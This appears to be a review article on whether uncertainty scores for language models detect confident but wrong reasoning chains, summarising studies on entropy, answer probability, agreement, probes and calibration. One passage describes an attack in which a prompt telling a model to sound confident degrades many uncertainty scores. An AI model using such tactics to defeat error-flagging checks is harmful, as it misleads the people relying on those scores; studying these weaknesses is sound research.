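# Can uncertainty estimates for language models be fooled by confident but wrong reasoning?

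## Reasoning chains, uncertainty scores and what it means to fool one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. The network then repeats the computation on the longer text. Many models now write intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before they answer. These chains raise accuracy on many multi-step problems, but they can contain mistakes.

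An uncertainty estimator is any procedure that turns a model's output or internal state into a score that should be higher when an error is more likely. When the score is high, a system can withhold the answer, pass the question to a person, or use more computation on it. These uses depend on the score rising when the reasoning goes wrong, which may not happen if a false step reads just like a true one.

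A price of 80 dollars rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. In the correct chain, 25% of 80 is 20, so the price rises to 100, and 25% of 100 is 25, so it falls to 75. In a wrong chain, the model reasons that equal changes in opposite directions cancel, and answers 80. The claim that the changes cancel is a confident wrong step, meaning an intermediate step that is false or invalid but that the model writes fluently, without hedging, or with high probability.

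### How an early error carries forward

Each token a model writes in a reasoning chain becomes input for the tokens that follow. Once the chain contains the words "the changes cancel", the network computes every later token from a context that includes them, and 80 is the number that fits. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) hypothesized that models learn in training to continue a text consistently with what is already there, including its mistakes. In its tests, prompting ChatGPT and GPT-4 to reason before answering improved their accuracy, but some chains contained a false claim that later steps built on. Because later errors usually depend on the first one, researchers who label faulty chains often mark only the first. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) does this, as does BIG-Bench Mistake, an older dataset of annotated chains.

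*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a bad first step affects the final answer. The researchers sampled 64 chains for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then cut each chain after its first step and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the full chain's accuracy was about 40% lower. Hard problems could cause both bad first steps and wrong final answers, which would exaggerate the link, so the researchers also grouped the problems by difficulty. Accuracy was still 43% lower on the hardest group and 33% lower on the easiest.

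Their second experiment is better evidence of causation. They took a correct worked solution, shifted its answer by 1 or 10, placed the altered solution at the start of a new chain and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached 94.8% accuracy with the unaltered solution and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B reached 71.4% and 37.0%. So most chains kept the planted answer, but many still reached the correct one.

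Larger models may recover from a faulty first step more often. Liao and colleagues also built a test of 53 problems, each with a faulty first step that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the models they tried lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-235B, the best performer, lost none. With only 53 problems, one answer changes accuracy by almost two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

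*How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failing chain. In "committed failure", the model settles on a wrong path near the start. In "persistent uncertainty", it never settles, and its uncertainty keeps growing to the end. The wrong price chain is a committed failure, which is harder for an uncertainty score to catch because there may be little uncertainty left to measure after the first few words.

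### The scores

**Token entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the model puts 0.97 on "cancel" and 0.03 on one other word, the entropy is 0.13 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Four equally likely words would give 1.39 nats. The formula does not account for whether the price changes really cancel. The score for a longer passage is the average entropy over its positions.

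**Answer-token likelihood** is the probability the model gives the tokens of its final answer after reading its own chain. For a question $x$, a chain $r$ and an answer of $L$ tokens:

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, r)$$

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) point out in *The Cost of Reasoning* that the product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, removes the effect of length and is 1.11 in both cases. Once a reasoning chain has reached an answer, it makes that answer's tokens likely, whether the answer is right or wrong.

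**Agreement** is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that match the most common one. Self-consistency picks that most common answer. If seven of ten chains end in 75 and three in 80, agreement is 0.7, and it stays 0.7 if the two answers are swapped. **Semantic entropy** groups the samples by meaning, so that "$75" and "75 dollars" count as one answer, and then computes entropy over the groups. Usually, a separate language model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other. A seven-to-three split gives 0.61 nats, and ten identical answers give zero, whether they are all 75 or all 80.

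**Stated confidence** is a confidence level the model writes out, such as "90%" or "almost certain". A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, then uses the probability the network assigns to "true" instead of a written number.

**Verifier scores** come from a model or program that evaluates the solution or its steps. A process reward model (PRM) is a network trained to score each step. A general language model can be prompted to do the same. A formal checker is a program that tests whether a step follows by exact rules, once the step has been translated into a language the program can process.

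Researchers also train **hidden-state probes**, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and predict whether an error is present.

These scores differ in how much of the model they need to see:

| Score | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, answer-token likelihood | Token probabilities from one output | Almost nothing beyond the original run |
| Agreement | Several outputs | A full chain for every sample |
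| Semantic entropy | Several outputs; the original version also uses their probabilities | The samples, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Stated confidence | One output | A few more tokens, or one more query |
| P(True) | Token probabilities of a short reply | One more query |
| Process reward model | The written steps | Labelled steps for training, then a pass of a second model |
| Language model as judge | The written solution | At least one more query, often to a second model |
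| Formal checker | Steps in a formal language | Translation and checking |
| Hidden-state probe | Internal activations | Labelled examples for training, then very little |

The choice of uncertainty score often depends first on access to the model's internals, and only then on accuracy. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) study only scores that don't require this access, because they regard all the leading models as black boxes. Most experiments on hidden states and token probabilities therefore use smaller models with public weights, and their results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

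### How to tell a good score from a bad one

An uncertainty score can be good in two different senses. It can rank wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones, or its values can be accurate as probabilities.

AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5 the score is misleading, because errors tend to get lower uncertainty scores than correct cases.

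Calibration is the match between probabilities and actual rates of being right: among answers that receive 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in bin $B_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence in that bin. The measure applies only to scores meant as probabilities, so an entropy of 0.13 nats would have to be converted to a probability before its calibration could be measured.

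A system can use the score for selective answering, accepting answers whose confidence passes a threshold and withholding or escalating the rest. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly, and three confidence scores grade the answers. With ten bins of equal width, the results are these:

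| Score | Confidence on the 6 correct answers | Confidence on the 4 errors | AUROC | Calibration error | Accepting at 0.97 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.374 | 6 accepted, none wrong |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | None accepted |
| C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.366 | 4 accepted, all wrong |

Score A is badly overconfident but still separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. Score B has no calibration error but does not distinguish between answers at all. Score C rates every wrong answer as more reliable than every correct one, yet its calibration error is slightly lower than A's. If fluent wrong reasoning turned a score like A into one like C, calibration error alone would not reveal that the ranking had reversed.

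Recalibration would not fix C either. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the number behind each confidence value by a constant before converting it to a probability. This moves extreme values towards the middle but doesn't change their order, so C's AUROC would still be zero.

Two other common measures are the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) and the Brier score. PRR measures how fast the error rate falls as a system rejects answers, starting with the most uncertain, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so it depends on both ranking and calibration.

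An uncertainty score with a good AUROC still needs a threshold for flagging wrong answers. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on one dataset to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on another dataset was from that target. For P(True) on Llama-3-8B, thresholds set on one group of trivia questions missed the target on similar questions by an average of 0.035, while thresholds set on school mathematics problems missed it by 0.255.

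All of these measures also need labels, and an "error" can be either a wrong step or a wrong final answer. A chain might begin "25% of 80 is 25, so the price is 105", then correct itself and finish at 75. A score that looks for wrong steps should rise at 105, while a score for the final answer should end low. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a warning in its grading instructions that a solution can reach the right final answer and still contain an earlier false step. Most research grades only the final output. Among 159 papers in a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 146 test scores against the correctness of the output, and 81 of those report ranking measures alone. A high AUROC in that literature usually means that the score detects wrong answers, and it may be little evidence of how well the score detects wrong steps.

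### The 2022 hypothesis that wrong answers vary

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) helped develop several of these scores in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They introduced P(True) and also tested whether a model repeats an answer it knows but makes up a different one each time when it doesn't know. For this test, they drew 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy of the answer distribution.

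The hypothesis held up fairly well on trivia, where entropy was lower on the questions the model got right. It did worse on HumanEval, a programming test, as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. The researchers concluded that answer entropy was "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows the answer. They had found a false alarm, in which the answers vary but are correct. A model that repeats the same wrong answer produces the opposite failure, a missed error, which the hypothesis doesn't account for.

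Another of their experiments comes closer to testing confident but wrong reasoning. They trained a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, and then added hints to school mathematics problems. The bad hints were the model's own reasoning chains that had ended in a wrong answer. The classifier gave lower scores with bad hints than with good ones, but the bad hints still partly fooled it. Hints from unrelated problems lowered the score. The classifier apparently detected irrelevant hints more easily than wrong ones.

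### Natural errors, planted errors and attacks

An uncertainty score is fooled when it indicates low risk even though the reasoning contains an error. This can happen in three ways, and a score that withstands one may fail on another.

A **natural error** is one the model makes unprompted, such as writing that the price changes cancel. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (2026) reports 2,017 of these from 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems by four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. At the first wrong step, average stated confidence ranged from 95.1% to 99.9% across the models, and its AUROC for telling wrong steps from sound ones was between 0.500 and 0.561.

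Natural errors are also hard for other scores to detect when the model is confident. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether short answers from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were correct. They started with the meanings of sampled answers as input, then added token probabilities, then hidden states. With every set of inputs, the classifiers performed worse as the test was narrowed to the answers the model was most confident in. Adding hidden states helped most on those confident errors, which is a point in favour of probes. However, the questions were short and factual, and the answers didn't involve long reasoning chains.

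A **planted error** is one that a tester inserts into a reasoning chain, for example by changing 100 to 105 in the middle of the price chain and letting the model continue. The tester knows where the error is and can compare the same chain with and without it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a hidden-state probe detected planted errors in five models with an AUROC above 0.98, while the models' stated confidence largely failed to reveal them. However, the probe could not predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

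An uncertainty score that catches planted errors well may not catch natural ones as well. Kadavath and colleagues had models of several sizes judge one another's answers and found that answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong. They suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to the limit of its ability to tell right from wrong ones. A wrong number that a tester inserts into a reasoning chain may likewise be easier to catch, because the model might never have written it.

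In an **attack**, someone optimises against the score itself, for example by searching for a prompt that makes every answer sound confident, whether right or wrong. Bakman and colleagues tried this on 19 scores. For Llama-3-8B they wrote an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation, and for GPT-4o-mini they found a similar one by automated search. The instruction left the questions and their correct answers unchanged, but many of the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPT-4o-mini, the scores that rely on token probabilities worsened most, and those that compare several sampled answers worsened less.

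## Answer probability and entropy after a wrong chain

The uncertainty scores that take the least compute are the probability and entropy of the final answer's tokens. They work fairly well when a model answers directly but much worse when it reasons first, because the reasoning chain usually determines the answer before the model generates those tokens.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Suppose a model gives substantial probability to two openings for the price problem, "25% of 80 is 20" and "the changes cancel". The decoding rule picks one at random and draws the second. The text doesn't show that the other opening was nearly as likely. The chain continues to "so the price returns to 80 dollars". For its final answer, the model then only has to repeat a number that is already there, so the probability of "80" is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0.

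That probability measures how well 80 fits the chain, but the user wants to know how likely 80 is to be right. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between language models, notes this limitation in its own confidence measure. The answer token comes after the reasoning, so its probability is conditional on that reasoning and does not measure the uncertainty before the reasoning began.

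Chains that contradict each other can therefore all look certain. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 chains from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and computed, for each chain, how far the log-probability of the chosen answer exceeded that of the next-best option. Among chains that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats. This means that in at least half of these chains, the model gave the chosen answer at least 700 million times the probability of any other option.

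Across the whole benchmark, a margin above 10 nats was about six percentage points more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. But Bahuguna found no clear difference between correct and wrong answers to the same question. The margin apparently carries some information about which questions the model can handle, but little about which of its chains to trust. This result comes from one model, because a planned replication on a second produced no usable data.

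### The uncertainty that one chain leaves out

A short derivation identifies what the score misses. Let $q$ be the question, $R$ the chain and $A$ the answer. The model writes chain $r$ with probability $p(r \mid q)$ and then gives answer $a$ with probability $p(a \mid q, r)$. Before any chain exists, the probability of the answer is an average over all the chains the model might write:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

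The entropy of this distribution is the total uncertainty about what the model will answer:

$$H(A \mid q) = -\sum_{r,a} p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)\, \log p(a \mid q)$$

The logarithm on the right can be rewritten so that the chain appears in it:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log \frac{p(a \mid q, r)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

Substituting this into the sum splits it into two parts:

$$H(A \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(A \mid q, R)\big] + I(A; R \mid q)$$

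The first part is the average entropy of the answer given a chain. The second is the mutual information between answer and chain, which is the average amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer, and is never negative. A score measured after one chain estimates only the first part, so it omits the uncertainty about which chain the model would write.

Some invented numbers for the price problem show how large the omission can be. Suppose 60% of chains lead to 80 and 40% lead to 75, and each chain yields its own answer with probability 0.98 and the other answer with probability 0.02. The overall probability of 80 is then

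$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.596$$

and the probability of 75 is 0.404. The total entropy is about 0.97 bits (a bit is the unit for base-2 logarithms, equal to 0.69 nats). After any one chain, the entropy is only 0.14 bits. The remaining 0.83 bits, about 85% of the total, are uncertainty about the chain. If a system accepts every answer with a probability above 0.95, it will accept nearly all of the model's answers to this question, and about 60% of them will be wrong.

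The identity holds for averages, so a single chain can leave more entropy than the total. A chain that ends undecided between 80 and 75 would leave one bit. The answer score fails when chains reach definite conclusions, which is what reasoning is supposed to do. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, writes the same identity and uses mutual information to measure how useful a chain is, because a useful chain narrows down the answer. But a chain that settles on 80 removes as much entropy as one that settles on 75.

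Sampling more chains helps only if the system compares their answers. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, a common score, averages the negative log-probability of several sampled answers. If the system conditions each answer's probability on the chain that produced it, extra samples only bring the average closer to the first part of the identity, 0.14 bits in the example. Counting the answers would show the 60–40 split. But even the total entropy measures only the model's uncertainty about its own answer. If every chain made the cancelling error, the total would also be 0.14 bits, with nearly all the probability on 80.

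### Ranking quality with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues measured the effect in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They tested four models with public weights: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. They also compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, answering directly, with a variant trained to reason.

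The questions came from four datasets. MathVista has mathematics problems with diagrams and charts, OK-VQA has image questions that require outside knowledge, and MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level exam questions. The task in Oxford-IIIT Pet is to name the breed of a cat or dog. This dataset served as a control because the task involves little reasoning.

The scores included several based on answer tokens (sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy and Monte Carlo sequence entropy), a yes-or-no query about the answer, and agreement among ten samples. The main measure was PRR (0 for random rejection, 1 for a perfect ranking). For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, the results for mean token entropy and agreement were these:

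| Dataset | Entropy, no reasoning | Entropy, prompted reasoning | Entropy, trained reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, prompted reasoning | Agreement, trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.413 | 0.171 | -0.056 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
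| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model's entropy ranked answers slightly worse than chance, even though the model was more accurate than the one that answered directly (80.3% versus 63.6%). The two models were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a chain. The prompted comparison is cleaner because the weights stay the same, and there the PRR of mean token entropy fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

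With prompted reasoning, agreement's PRR rose for every model on MathVista, OK-VQA and MMMU-Pro-Vision, but fell for every model on Oxford-IIIT Pet, by between 0.054 and 0.262. Even on that dataset, agreement still ranked answers better than mean token entropy did for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. The yes-or-no query gave mixed results.

Monte Carlo sequence entropy is a useful comparison because it uses the same ten samples as agreement. On MathVista, its PRR fell from 0.440 without reasoning to 0.279 with prompting and 0.036 in the reasoning-trained model, as the identity predicts for a score that averages certainty within each chain. The one clear exception was MMMU-Pro-Vision, where it ranked the reasoning-trained model's answers better than agreement did, with a PRR of 0.556. Answer tokens can evidently keep some useful information after a chain, at least on hard exam questions.

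A team that monitors only how many wrong answers its system accepts could miss the loss in ranking quality. Welch and colleagues also computed the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all coverage levels. With mean token entropy on MathVista, this risk fell from 0.146 to 0.130 under prompted reasoning, even though the ranking lost more than half its quality. The risk fell because the model made fewer errors, which outweighed the score's weaker ability to find the remaining ones.

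Reasoning also increased the calibration error of answer probability in most settings, for example from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3-9B on MathVista, but reduced the calibration error of agreement in all 16 settings. Answer probability was the best-calibrated score in 13 settings without reasoning, while agreement was best in 13 with reasoning.

### Why confidence rises

Welch and colleagues call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. As a chain converges on a conclusion, the answer becomes predictable from the chain before the model states it. They compared each answer's confidence with and without reasoning, grouping the questions by whether the model was right each time. With reasoning, scores based on answer tokens tended to rise in every group, including questions the model got wrong both times. Scores based on agreement or the yes-or-no query did not rise systematically.

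Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged, so an equal rise for right and wrong answers would not by itself damage the ranking. Some answers must gain more than others for reasons unrelated to correctness. One such reason seems to be how often the chain mentions its answer. In all four datasets, answers mentioned more often had higher answer-token confidence, even among wrong answers alone. An answer of "80" would therefore tend to score as more certain if the chain mentioned it five times instead of once, although repetition is not evidence that the price is 80.

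Length is a less likely cause. Confidence was lower after longer chains, even when the researchers controlled for correctness, probably because harder problems take more steps. *U-Space* (2026) tested length directly by inserting counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on) before a fixed answer. The probability score, which depends only on the first token scored, stayed nearly constant as the sequences grew. Adding unrelated text does not seem to inflate confidence in the answer.

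*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, especially on tasks where the extra depth does not improve accuracy. Overconfidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so models can be more overconfident on long chains even if their confidence is lower, because accuracy on hard problems may be lower still.

Welch and colleagues also tested an extreme case, in which the model reasoned through and answered 200 MathVista problems again with its earlier reasoning and answers still in the context. After one round, the probability of the answer's tokens was close to 1, but they report that the model was not becoming more accurate. Asking a model to reconsider in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to check its confidence.

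### Removing the answer from the chain

A correlation between answer mentions and confidence does not show that the mentions raise confidence, because a model might repeat an answer more often when it is already confident. To test this, Welch and colleagues replaced every exact occurrence of the predicted answer in finished chains with a mask symbol and had the model recompute the probability of that answer. They left the final answer unchanged, so accuracy could not change. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

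The test used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with prompted reasoning, and only questions whose chain contained the predicted answer (about 3,900 on OK-VQA). These were the PRR values for answer probability:

| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 | -0.032 |

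On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered most of the lost ranking quality. Random masking also helped a little, so perhaps a fifth of the gain came from damaging the chain, regardless of which part was masked. On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and random masking made the ranking worse.

The MathVista result is stronger evidence about cause than it first looks, because masking the answer beat masking random tokens by 0.232, close to the 0.265 on OK-VQA. If random masking fairly measures the harm done by removing tokens from a chain, answer mentions distort the score by a similar amount on both datasets. But random tokens are often unimportant words, while the answer is one of the most informative words in the chain, so masking other key words, such as intermediate results, would be a stricter test.

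The experiment gives good evidence that explicit mentions of the answer are one cause of the failure in this model, but it doesn't establish that they are the only cause. In the wrong price chain, masking leaves "the changes cancel, so the price returns to" followed by a blank. The model can still fill in 80 from the starting price, so the false step determines the answer even when the answer is hidden. In mathematics, the earlier steps often imply the result, which may be why masking recovered so little on MathVista.

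Masking is a repair that takes only one more pass over an existing chain, whereas agreement needs several new chains. On OK-VQA, the masked score reached 0.475, close to agreement's 0.478 with ten samples, although the agreement figure covers the whole dataset. On MathVista, agreement reached 0.684, far above anything masking achieved. Masking also requires access to token probabilities and an answer that a program can find by exact match. A search for "80" would miss "eighty dollars" and could delete an 80 that is only the starting price.

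Masking may therefore be worth trying for short factual answers, but it is not reliable for multi-step reasoning, where one false step can determine everything after it. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) takes a similar precaution, removing standalone final-answer strings from chains before computing uncertainty, to reduce what it calls "trivial answer leakage".

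### Wrong answers gain more confidence

Text-only models show a similar problem. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-11B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Yi-1.5-9B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each model answered the questions twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning, and they recorded the probability of the chosen letter. Every model was more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones.

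Part of that difference may arise because correct answers generally had higher probabilities to begin with, which left them less room to rise. The result is still a problem because reasoning narrowed the gap in probability between right and wrong answers, and a system that uses probabilities to tell them apart relies on that gap.

Reasoning also changes which letter a model picks, so the researchers looked separately at questions where the model chose the same letter under both prompts. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so only the confidence can differ. Calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Across all questions, it rose for five models and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, probably because their gains in accuracy outweighed the added confidence.

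Fu and colleagues did not measure how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. In one of their examples, a coherent but wrong chain about a moral question led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, which still gave some warning because the probability after correct reasoning was typically 99% or more. In another, the model's chain listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, but the model then correctly chose it as the option that is not a symptom. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly, even though the reasoning contradicted the answer. Implicit answer conditioning doesn't easily explain that increase, so other effects may contribute.

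Later work on text-only multiple choice found that the ranking gets worse too. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on MMLU. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4% and its entropy over the options fell by 87%, but the AUROC of its token probabilities for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.718 to 0.642. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell less, from 0.800 to 0.761.

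Cheng and colleagues then tested eight error-detection methods on longer answers and summaries, and AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings. They describe methods that compare several samples as more robust, but the advantage was modest. Perplexity got worse in 64 of its 96 settings, compared with 48 and 56 for two methods based on multiple samples.

Confident errors matter most when a system can tolerate very few mistakes. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), models classified prompts as safe or unsafe, and the researchers used the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Reasoning generally improved the AUROC, but the models did better without reasoning when fewer than 1% of safe prompts could trigger a false alarm. The researchers also tracked this probability through individual chains and found that extended reasoning could make a model more confident in a misclassification.

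*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that, with the same 8-billion-parameter weights, higher answer probability predicts a correct answer when reasoning is off but a wrong one when reasoning is on.

The failure is common, but some models largely avoid it. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked several vision-language models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image and measured how well answer entropy separated false "yes" answers from true ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for the Qwen3-VL-8B model that answers directly and 0.492 for its reasoning-trained counterpart. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also wrote chains for nearly every question, reached 0.716.

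Singal explains the difference with the first part of the identity. When a chain fully settles the answer, the entropy left after it is near zero, and how often this happens depends on the model's training. The questions also matter, since the same Qwen reasoning model reached 0.662 on a harder set of visual illusions, edited images and charts. The gap between the two reasoning models is uncertain because each gave only about 35 false "yes" answers to the object questions. The effect's size in today's strongest systems is unknown, because all of Singal's models had 8 or 9 billion parameters and the strongest model Fu and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

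## Entropy and sensitivity measured step by step

Because of implicit answer conditioning, the probability of the final answer reflects little of any uncertainty earlier in the chain. A score computed over the whole chain might still detect it.

Researchers measure uncertainty along a reasoning chain in two main ways. The first records token entropy at every position as the model writes. This takes less computation than the second, but it mixes uncertainty about the reasoning with uncertainty about the wording. The second cuts the chain after each step and has the model answer from what it has written so far. These provisional answers show how settled the model's answer is. Sampling several of them gives an entropy over answers at each step, but can take several times as many tokens as the chain itself. Measuring only the entropy of the first answer token takes less computation.

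Neither procedure guarantees a warning. Suppose that in the price problem, before any reasoning, 60% of provisional answers are 80 and 40% are 75, which is an entropy of 0.67 nats. After "the changes cancel", nearly all of them are 80, and the entropy stays near zero to the end. The false step lowers the entropy just as a correct step would.

### The shape of the uncertainty curve

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of this curve predicts a wrong final answer. Five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters solved school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and short logic puzzles from ProntoQA. At each token, the researchers computed three quantities:

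- the entropy over the next token
- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model chose
- the squared length of the gradient of that probability with respect to the model's parameters, which estimates how much the probability would change if training had produced slightly different parameters

They computed the same quantities for the model's eventual final answer, which gave six curves per chain. They then reduced each curve to five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how closely it fits a straight line. These 30 numbers are the chain's uncertainty trace profile. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression to predict from the profile whether the final answer was correct. For comparison they used Self-Certainty, an existing score that measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. These were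 the AUROC values:

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

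The profiles do well on GSM8K, but the model with the best result there is close to chance on ProntoQA. The researchers note that GSM8K is old enough that the models probably trained on it. Each classifier was also trained on labelled chains from the same model and dataset it was tested on, so the table doesn't show how well a profile would work on a new task.

The best AUROC on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801, almost as high as with full chains. If this held generally, a system could abandon a failing chain early. But 300 tokens may be most of a GSM8K solution, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used only 235 tokens on average in another experiment on the benchmark.

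Wrong chains generally had higher entropy throughout, and their entropy fell less steeply. (The paper's abstract and detailed results agree on the slope, but its discussion states the reverse.) The gradient measure for the final answer, however, was lower for wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as poorly supported steps leading to an answer that lies closer to the training data than correct answers do. If so, familiar mistakes are a particular problem for a score based only on the answer.

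An uncertainty curve that predicts a wrong answer may still not show where the error is. In one example, Qwen3 had to say how much more likely one dice result was than another. It correctly computed the two probabilities as 50% and 25%, then chose the ratio instead of the difference and answered 200% instead of 25%. At that choice, the uncertainty signal was about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the signal had many earlier peaks, and the largest came at formatting boundaries such as the heading for the final answer. Someone who didn't already know where the error was could not have found it from the height of the peak.

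### Chains that settle steadily

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used provisional answers instead. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one chain for each problem. After each step, Zhao sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens and computed the entropy of their answers. A chain counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ from one step to the next:

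$$H_{k+1} \le H_k + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every step } k, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

In the main experiment, on 300 GSM8K problems, monotone chains were right 68.8% of the time and other chains 46.8%. Zhao then repeated the test on the full benchmark, on 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark and with a second model. The last column of this table, calculated from Zhao's counts and percentages, is the share of all wrong answers that came from monotone chains:

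| Test | Monotone chains | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other | Wrong answers from monotone chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 300 problems | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 62% |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 44% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 16% |
| GSM8K, 300 problems, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% | 23% |

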